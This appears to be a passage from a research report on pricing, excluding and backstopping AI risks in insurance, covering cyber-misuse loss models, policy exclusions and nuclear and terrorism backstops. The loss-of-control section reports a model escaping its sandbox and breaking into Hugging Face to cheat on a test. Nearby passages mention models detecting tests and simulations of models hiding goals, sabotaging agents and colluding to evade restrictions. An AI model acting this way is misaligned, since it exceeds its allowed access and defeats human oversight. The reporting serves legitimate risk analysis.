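The millionfold spread in the last row occurs only if all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are instead unrelated, the 90% range for the added loss is roughly $900,000 to $2.7 billion. This assumes that each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its estimate, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one unknown fact, such as how capable the next generation of models will be, affects all three inputs, the range widens towards the millionfold spread.

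This uncertainty also raises the price of insurance. Under the same assumptions, the median estimate of the loss is $50 million, but the average is about $945 million because a few very large possible losses pull it up. An insurer that based its price on the median would charge far too little. If it capped its payout at $2 billion per event, its average loss would fall to about $250 million, so the cap would do more to make the risk affordable than a somewhat better estimate of any one input.

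The formula is more reliable for comparing safeguards. A measure that halves both success rates halves the loss, whatever the number of attempts or the damage. An insurer could therefore have good reason to offer a 50% discount even if it is very unsure what the full premium should be.

### Turning test scores into losses

The most detailed attempt to estimate such inputs comes from SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, and its collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cybercrime, sabotage and espionage. It follows the six steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the damage without AI, pick indicators of AI ability, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results.

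Their main example is a type of gang that has about ten members and extorts businesses with 75 to 250 employees. They estimated that without AI, 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives worldwide losses of $102 million a year.

Each input is a chain of rough guesses. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by assuming that 200 have the right size and skill, that 40% of those attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those use this form of extortion, and that 29% of the remainder break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

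To estimate how AI would change these numbers, they used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 flaws found in real software. They picked five problems from each and ranked them by difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each problem, the experts imagined criminals with an AI model that could solve that problem but nothing harder, and estimated the inputs again.

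For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then gave a second set. A computer drew values at random from these ranges, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. Each time, it drew all the values from the same expert's ranges, so that a pessimist's high estimates were multiplied together.

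Because nine people could not estimate thousands of inputs, Murray and colleagues also used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude with different professional backgrounds. The detailed results they published for the extortion gangs come from these simulated experts:

| Criminals' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
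| Good enough to master both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the 2025 models, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range is probably still too narrow. The human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of completing each step, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs.

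This range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Under the original estimates, the gangs succeed 128 times a year. If those attacks were independent and equally costly, the yearly total would typically vary by only about 9% through chance. An insurer can reduce that variation by selling more policies, but it still won't know whether the average is $9 million or $1.75 billion.

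Some results were also artefacts of the method. In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI reduced the damage, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely. If the limits are 1 and 40 gangs and the most likely number is 10, the average is 13.5. Narrowing the limits to 8 and 12 lowers the average to 10, although the most likely number is still 10.

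Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that other experts can find the input they disagree with, which is hard to do with a general warning.

### Why the inputs go out of date

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a 12-month policy, so claims data describe weaker systems than the ones an insurer is about to cover. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best model solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Laux and colleagues report that the first documented extortion attack run from start to finish by an AI agent came nine months later, in July 2026.

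Incident records also contain little information about what AI contributed. Databases of software flaws typically don't note whether an attacker used AI, and as more criminals use it, researchers will lose the comparison group of attacks without AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to revise their estimates whenever a much stronger model or a new kind of attack appears, instead of waiting for an annual review. They doubted that the field had enough money and staff to keep up.

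*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using test results in place of past claims, because an insurer can test a new model before it has caused any losses. But a benchmark only measures whether a model can do something under test conditions, not how many people will try to misuse it, how well their targets defend themselves or what the damage will cost. Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test, and some models can detect when someone is testing them.

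Researchers can check some inputs directly by giving the same task to people with and without AI help. Such trials work best when success is fairly common. Researchers would need about 4,700 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 1% at the usual significance level. They could run that many with AI agents on simulated computer networks, but would struggle to do so with human volunteers.

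*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyber attackers adapt to defences, as terrorists do, and that models built on past data quickly become obsolete. Murray and colleagues held defences fixed in their model, reasoning that attackers tend to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. If defenders catch up, the model will overstate the damage. It will understate the damage if criminals invent a kind of attack outside its nine scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give only a lower bound for this reason.

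One recommended approach is to build several models with different assumptions and compare the results. If the models give different estimates of the loss but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, an insurer can require that safeguard without deciding which estimate is right.

### Large accidents and loss of control

These methods can estimate losses from large insured accidents, such as a long outage at a major AI provider or a wave of extortion attacks. Insurers have claims data from similar events, engineers can test many of the steps that lead to a loss, and policy limits cap the payout. The estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but experience can improve them.

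Loss of control is much harder to model, although its first steps have already happened. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI was testing a new model in an environment with no internet connection. The model found previously unknown software flaws, reached a machine that was online and broke into Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat on the test. Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents. An insurer could use such cases to estimate how often an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, and perhaps what a typical break-in costs.

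To get from there to a catastrophe, a modeller has to estimate the chance of steps that have never happened. If ten such escapes occur a year, three more things must go wrong before one becomes a disaster, and experts put the chance of each between 0.1% and 10%, then the disaster could happen between once in 100 years and once in 100 million years. Modellers of cyberattacks can start from a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but no such catalogue exists for loss of control.

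*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score meant to predict which models will escape human control. Nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so the researchers test the score in contained simulations, where a model might change itself beyond authorised limits, sabotage other AI agents, hide its goals or work with other models to get around restrictions. A score that predicts such behaviour could help an insurer or regulator compare models, but it would not give the probability that the behaviour would defeat real defences, or the damage that would follow.

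Extinction would leave no insured loss to model. Researchers can still draw an event tree that ends in extinction, but they would estimate its probabilities with the same kind of judgement Carlsmith used for his six premises.

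## Why insurers exclude or cap AI losses

Few insurers have a loss model for AI, and many are excluding AI losses from their policies. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Far fewer insurers sell AI cover, and their limits are rarely above $50 million.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging a new risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI.

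| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | It can afford the worst case | One fault can disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss amount | A typical claim is moderate | Fines, lawsuits and fraud can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Claims data are scarce and uses vary widely |
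| Information asymmetry | It knows roughly what the customer knows | It can't easily check how a customer uses AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may price out small businesses |
| Acceptable limits | Cover is high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
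| Legal permissibility | The law allows cover and is reasonably settled | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing |

The Geneva Association calls these ratings "inherently subjective". CSIS relies on them but reports them inconsistently. In its list of main judgments, AI fails on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, and the other six criteria are at risk. In its fuller discussion, AI fails on average loss amount instead of loss frequency, and five of the other criteria are strained and one is satisfied. The fuller discussion has the right three failures, because they are the ones Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) single out in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the summary of the Geneva assessment.

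The mistake matters because a shortage of claims should ease over time. The Geneva Association expects losses to become frequent enough in the medium term, and according to CSIS, the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

CSIS's failing grade for average loss is less convincing because it relies on comparing two different kinds of loss. CSIS argues that systems that confidently generate false content have cost anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars (Air Canada's chatbot) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic's settlement with authors). But Anthropic settled over pirated books, not false content, and an insurer would price those risks separately.

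Information asymmetry is harder to solve. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little data on customers' AI use when selling a policy. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses also found signs of adverse selection, because businesses that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover.

AI risks also differ widely in how insurable they are. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses Berliner's criteria for insurability to six and scores several AI risks separately. False output meets all six, as does model drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. The failure of a model that many businesses use does not meet three of them, because the losses are not independent, have no clear maximum and would cost too much to insure.

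### Silent cover and exclusions

Most older business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so a policy written with ordinary negligence or data theft in mind may have to pay when AI causes the harm. Insurers call this silent cover. It may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to an estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells policies that explicitly cover AI.

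When a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, known as silent cover, insurers and customers can't be sure what it covers. More than 60% of medium-sized and large businesses in the Geneva survey believed that their insurance already covered generative AI. Yet a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover damage done by a rogue AI agent. Insurers also can't easily measure their exposure from past claims. The insurer Allianz Commercial warned in November 2026 that confirmed AI claims understate this exposure, because other losses are hidden inside cyber, liability and directors' policies (Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

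An exclusion settles the question in the insurer's favour. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, writes standard wording that underpins roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Its generative AI exclusions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions:

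- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. CG 40 47 would remove the shop's cover for the claim, but CG 40 48 would not, because the injury is bodily.

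The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If shareholders sued a company's directors over a failed product and mentioned that engineers had designed it with AI, Berkley could try to refuse the claim even if AI had nothing to do with the failure. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

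By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, but that count doesn't show what share of policies they affect. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO clauses, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

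Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payment at a small fraction of the policy's full limit. Brokers, who arrange cover for businesses, have argued against broad exclusions. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh said that AI is often one of several causes of a familiar kind of loss, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in wide cover, but the objection is sound. If a thief uses a cloned voice to trick an accountant into paying a false invoice, the loss is both an AI loss and an ordinary fraud.

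### Which AI risks insurers cover

The grid that CSIS uses to illustrate insurers' retreat from AI risks is poor evidence of it. The grid sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy, and about 80% of its squares show an exclusion. But it is based on work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO introduced its exclusions, and many squares pair a risk with a policy that was never meant to cover it, such as patent infringement with employment insurance.

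*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* offers a newer and more detailed map, dated May 2026. Its researchers listed 55 threats and 26 insurance products or exclusions, which makes 1,430 pairs. Three people independently judged from public documents whether each product covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no visible position, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. In 969 pairs they found no position. The other 461 divided as follows:

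| Position | Pairs | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures don't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. The researchers chose 14 of the 26 products because they offer AI cover, and a start-up's new policy counts as much as a standard form used across the country. They also counted a threat as covered if a product's marketing named it, so they treat their total as an upper limit. Their count of exclusions may be too low, because they counted only three threats as excluded by the ISO clauses, and a court could read "arising out of" generative AI to include many more.

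The map is more useful for comparing threats. Nine products cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover false output, while none covers employees' unauthorised use of AI. Cover doesn't closely follow reported harm. None of the 3,054 public incidents in a companion study was attributed to model drift, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Drift is gradual and may seldom reach the news, so the comparison probably understates the harm it causes.

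### What a business can buy

The policies on sale differ in what triggers a payment.

| Seller | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla | A claim or loss from AI errors, false output, poor performance or regulatory violations |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI made during the policy period |
| AIUC | An AI agent gives false output, leaks data or infringes intellectual property |
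| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, use of material without permission, or a breach of the EU's AI Act |
| PICC (China) | A formal claim that AI content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation |

Munich Re's policy is the easiest to price. For example, if a software company guarantees that its fraud detector will miss no more than 5% of frauds and it misses 8%, Munich Re covers the compensation the company owes its customers. Nobody has to prove negligence, and the insurer can test the detector before it sets a premium. AXA XL covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which leaves out the many businesses that just use ChatGPT.

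Armilla offers up to $25 million of coverage per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that limits across the market start at $2 million and that yearly premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. New sellers are still entering the market. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for US businesses that deploy AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

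Frontier developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough for their largest claims. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That is a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors, and it would pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each. It is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout estimated a single company could obtain by stacking policies, so insurers evidently have far more money than they are willing to risk on an AI developer.

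Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims that it agrees to cover. A business that pays $100,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss of any other kind could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. If the business's own insurer excludes AI losses, the business bears the rest.

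### Ten thousand policies and one model

Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers can't afford to have one AI provider's mistake cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. It should expect 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than about $127 million only once in 200 years, which is manageable.

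Now suppose every customer relies on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, and all claims come from its failure. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. By the formula used earlier for the flooded valley, the premium per policy rises from about $10,000 to $57,000.

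A mix of separate and shared failures is more realistic, and harder to detect. If each policy has a 0.9% chance each year of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of failing with all the others, the average loss doesn't change. The 1-in-200 loss falls to about $116 million, because the shared failure is too rare to affect it. The insurer looks slightly safer by that measure, yet it has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. It has a 98% chance of going 20 years without a shared failure.

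An insurer can limit this danger without knowing how likely it is. If it can afford to lose $500 million in one event, it can sell full cover to 500 users of the model, or it can keep all 10,000 customers and pay each at most $50,000 when the shared model fails. Low limits therefore make sense even for an insurer that thinks such a failure is unlikely.

A fault in a widely used AI model would probably not cause a full claim on every policy. An outage stops the model for everyone, but a fault in its medical answers harms only the businesses that use it for medicine. CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But CrowdStrike's faulty update did hit many companies at once, as CSIS notes, and the insured loss was no more than $1.5 billion. Losses from an AI failure might be equally limited, though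 insurers have no comparable AI event to check against. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no product that covers losses accumulated across many insurers' customers, and CSIS wants a government backstop for those losses.

### Models that insurers cannot test

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that existing tests don't give insurers the evidence they need to estimate how a shared model might fail. Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock explained in June 2026 that benchmarks measure ability, but insurers need to know how a model fails, how often, and whether many customers would suffer at once (Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). When developers shape their models around the tests, rival models can also become more alike, so they may fail in the same way.

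Insurers can't test some models. For example, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners, partly because it was so good at finding software flaws. Pocock said a model can't be meaningfully priced if it can't be independently evaluated.

Insurers can price a risk with few past claims, as nuclear insurers do, and Pocock accepts that they could add a charge for uncertainty. But customers who chose safer models would overpay if insurers couldn't tell which models were safer. Suppose some models have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 million claim and others have a 2% chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would need to charge at least $5,000 a year for the first kind and $20,000 for the second. Otherwise, it might charge everyone $20,000, and customers would save nothing by choosing the safer model. Pocock also warns that insurers may fall back on size and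 brand as signs of safety. More customers would then use the same few models, which would make accumulation worse.

### Grave danger or missing data

The exclusions could mean that insurers consider AI gravely dangerous. Some of the filings support this interpretation. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley warned that generative AI could expose them to billions of dollars in claims.

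But an insurer has reason to exclude AI even if the danger is small. It charged nothing for AI in its older policies, so it has collected no premium to cover AI claims. Asking for an exclusion is easy and doesn't oblige the insurer to use it. In October 2026, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, still reported "very limited claim activity to date". Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses.

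Cyber insurance began in much the same way. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Insurers then removed cyber losses from general policies while specialists developed separate cover, and large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers claims to learn from. The process took about 20 years. Fenwick, a law firm, sees AI insurance following a similar path faster.

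The cyber insurance market grew even though insurers never learned to assess their customers' security well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that insurers' security requirements stayed shallow and that insurers enforced them inconsistently. Information asymmetry may therefore make AI cover worse without preventing a market from forming.

A lack of data explains most of the exclusions better than grave danger does. The ISO clauses exclude familiar defamation and injury claims, and specialist insurers already cover false output and copyright infringement. But more data would not make losses independent when many policyholders rely on the same model. An insurer that knew the chance of a $10 billion loss was exactly 1 in 1,000 would still need enough capital to pay it if it occurred.

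Under either explanation, the exclusions and caps don't measure the risk of extinction. An insurer estimates the claims it will receive under its policies, usually for the next year and only up to a limit. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies also faced a 1% yearly chance that AI would kill everyone. It would pay nothing in that event, so its expected payments would fall from $100 million to $99 million, and the correct premium would be slightly lower even though the danger was greater. An insurer that expects extinction and one that thinks it impossible could have the same reasons to exclude AI. If AI cover later became cheap and widely available, that would not be evidence that the risk of extinction had fallen.

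## Compulsory insurance, industry pools and government backstops

Without government intervention, most insurers exclude AI catastrophes or cap what they would pay for them. Insurers were similarly reluctant to cover nuclear accidents in the 1950s and terrorism after 2001. The US government responded by requiring companies to buy or offer cover, making reactor owners share one another's losses, and raising the possibility of public money for the rest. Some researchers want similar arrangements for AI, both to compensate victims and because, they argue, an insurer with billions of dollars at stake would make AI developers more careful.

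### When insurance makes an activity safer

Insurers have helped shape safety rules before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still turn its model codes into law, as CSIS recounts. Insurers can inspect customers, charge more for bad practice, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. US car insurers, for example, campaigned to make airbags compulsory.

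Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose an uninsured developer takes enough care to keep the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident at 1%. Once insured, it cuts back on testing and the chance rises to 1.5%. If the insurer's inspections then lower the chance to 0.8%, the expected harm is $16 million a year instead of the original $20 million, and insurance has made the public safer. If inspections lower it only to 1.2%, they have reduced the risk, but the public is still worse off than if the developer had never bought insurance.

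Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect when it makes firms more careful, and finds examples of both this and the opposite. In some studies, firms became less careful when insured against frequent, minor pollution, but more careful when insured against oil spills and leaking storage tanks. This is probably because an insurer can survive a series of small claims and learn from them, while a single large claim might bankrupt it.

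Insurers can also reduce the claims they pay without reducing harm, for example by helping a customer hide evidence of negligence. Trout considers this the worst way for the strategy to fail. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, because insurers would then gain less from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents.

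### Trout's mandate for frontier developers

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If the law made many AI businesses buy around $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn the right price from claims. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, according to CSIS.

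Trout proposes a narrower and much larger requirement:

1. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes that the law names. These might include the failure of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and widespread failures of AI agents. Insurers could not exclude them.
2. Each developer would have to carry about $2 billion of cover or more.
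3. Cover from a developer's own captive would not count, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. The nuclear liability law is less strict, since the text published by OpenJurist lets reactor owners use self-insurance as part of their basic protection.
4. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it could force insurance companies to form a joint pool and sell them the cover.

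A mutual returns unspent premiums to its members, so it should cost less than a commercial insurer. Its members also have reason to watch one another, because each helps pay for the others' accidents. Trout imagines AI developers lending engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done for their own industry bodies.

Trout expected the main benefit of insurance to be paying victims when a developer could not, but concluded that other problems matter more. Developers are racing for market share, and many founders are overconfident. Each developer's safety research also helps rivals that did not pay for it, and a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all. A mutual insurer could help with these last two problems by funding shared research and setting common standards.

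It is less obvious that a mutual would slow the race. If its owners all want to release models quickly, they may agree on lenient standards. Trout relies on the mutual's financial rating to stop them from setting premiums too low, but a rating agency judges whether an insurer can pay its claims, not whether its customers are safe. Trout also accepts that where courts judge care by industry practice, a monopoly insurer has less reason to fund research that would raise that standard of care.

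### What $2 billion of cover would cost

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover to a developer, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit.

The formula used earlier for the flooded valley gives a rough idea of the risk behind those quotes. If the insurer holds enough money to pay the full limit, and its investors want an extra 5% a year on it, a premium of 6% implies an expected loss of 1.3% of the limit, equivalent to a claim for the full amount about once every 77 years. A premium of 10% implies an expected loss of 5.5%, or a full claim about once every 18 years. Allowing for expenses and a charge for uncertainty would make the implied accidents rarer, so the quotes are better evidence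 of insurers' caution than of the danger.

However, nobody has offered $2 billion of cover at these rates. Trout expects insurers not to supply much more than $500 million, a quarter of the requirement. A mutual would have to provide most of the rest. If five developers each paid it $160 million a year, it would need two and a half years without a claim to collect $2 billion. To cover a claim of that size from the first day, it would need $400 million from each member up front, or $2 billion of reinsurance. Even then it could pay only one full claim, so a flaw shared by several members' models could bankrupt it.

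### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would improve AI safety, because they found that cyber insurers imposed only shallow security requirements. In CSIS's account of their study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably also helped finance the criminals whose attacks they insured against. Trout, citing the same study, adds that insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches hidden.

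Trout replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards, and that even crude premiums based on a company's size and sector would limit the amount of risky activity. A haulage firm that pays a fixed premium for each lorry has a reason to run fewer lorries, even if the insurer cannot tell its good drivers from its bad ones.

Compulsory insurance restrains a developer's activity only if the premium rises with that activity. A developer that must carry a fixed $2 billion of cover might pay the same whether it trains one large model or five. A developer that earns $500 million a year might give up frontier development if it faced a premium of $160 million, which is nearly a third of its revenue. One that earns $50 billion would barely notice the same premium, at 0.3% of revenue. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with activity for smaller developers, but the largest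 developers' activity most needs restraining.

CSIS draws a different conclusion from the cyber record. Cyber insurers never acquired a reliable way to check customers' security and never pooled their incident data systematically, so CSIS wants governments to build both for AI. Its four recommendations are:

- **An incident database.** A federal standards agency would collect voluntary, anonymous reports of AI failures. The model is an aviation system, run by NASA since 1976, in which pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. A separate law would make companies report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
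- **A working group on exclusions.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI.
- **A federal backstop.** Congress would prepare a plan for catastrophic losses, but wait for better data before settling its size.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Independent organisations would check AI systems against agreed standards, and insurers could rely on the results.

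Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting of AI incidents, so the first recommendation has support from people who disagree about insurance. CSIS argues that AI failures are safer to disclose than software flaws, because knowing that a model invented a medical code does not help an attacker. This argument is weaker for the incidents most relevant to catastrophe, because a report on how someone got past a model's safeguards against biological weapons could help others do the same.

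Connecticut has adopted a version of the fourth recommendation. From July 2027 it may license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial, and courts will give the verifiers' findings some weight as evidence. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that bills in two states would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being strict. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS study.

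### The Price-Anderson Act and a $20 billion loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for an AI backstop. It caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and funds compensation in layers. *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists the current amounts.

The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each site. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit. The rates that insurers quoted for AI were 20 to 33 times as high.

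All the reactor owners fund the second layer. After an accident that costs more than $500 million, each owner must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge could raise it to about $15.8 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an older figure of about $13 billion for this layer.

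That report also describes a third layer in which the government pays, but the act does not guarantee that payment. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that Congress must "thoroughly review" the accident and take the action needed to compensate the public. Congress would still have to approve any payment above about $16.3 billion, and the act does not say where the money would come from.

If an AI accident did $20 billion of damage and the nuclear rules applied unchanged, private insurance would pay the first $500 million and the industry pool the next $15.8 billion, leaving $3.7 billion for Congress to consider. Victims might also have to wait for their money, because owners need not contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full pool would take more than six years.

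The pool would be far smaller if AI developers funded it on the same terms. If five developers each contributed as much as one reactor, the second layer would hold about $830 million, leaving $18.7 billion of the loss uncovered. To match the nuclear pool, each developer would have to contribute about $3.2 billion, just after a disaster that might have frightened away its investors or led the government to suspend its products.

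Collecting the money after an accident may also do little to prevent accidents. Congress made reactor owners share one another's losses in 1975, but Trout notes that they formed an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance to a mutual insurer. The accident may have done more to prompt this self-policing than the change in payment did, so the example only modestly supports charging AI developers in advance.

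### The terrorism backstop

After September 11, insurers withdrew the terrorism cover that banks required for loans, and major building projects stopped. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, though customers need not buy it, and commits the Treasury to paying part of the losses from an attack, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains.

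Insurers returned to the market, but the government charges them nothing in advance for its backstop, and any later charge is essentially a flat rate that does not depend on risk. Trout cites evidence that this has made US insurers less careful than those in countries with comparable schemes.

Insurers have also come to depend on the promise. When the act briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the senator's office. Policyholders lost their terrorism cover without notice. The senator was promoting a renewal of the act, but the episode shows how quickly the AI exclusions now on file could take effect.

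By September 2026 both houses of Congress had approved seven-year extensions of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). In December the House passed a bill that went to the president for signature (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The act can already apply to a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, so it could cover some attacks in which terrorists use AI, but not an accident or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

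### Catastrophe bonds without a trigger

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors' money, a much larger source than insurers' own capital, but they are expensive because the full amount must sit in a trust from the start. For $500 million of protection, the AI bond described earlier would cost $50 million to $70 million a year (10% to 14%), compared with $30 million to $50 million for insurance at the rates quoted to Trout. In the cyber market, bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

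Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so investors would need an expensive outside assessment to price such a bond sensibly. Supporters hope that the price would also reveal what investors collectively know about AI risk, but like an insurance premium, it would contain almost no information about extinction.

The larger difficulty is the trigger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses the cost and complexity of AI bonds but does not propose one, and each kind of trigger used for hurricanes runs into trouble:

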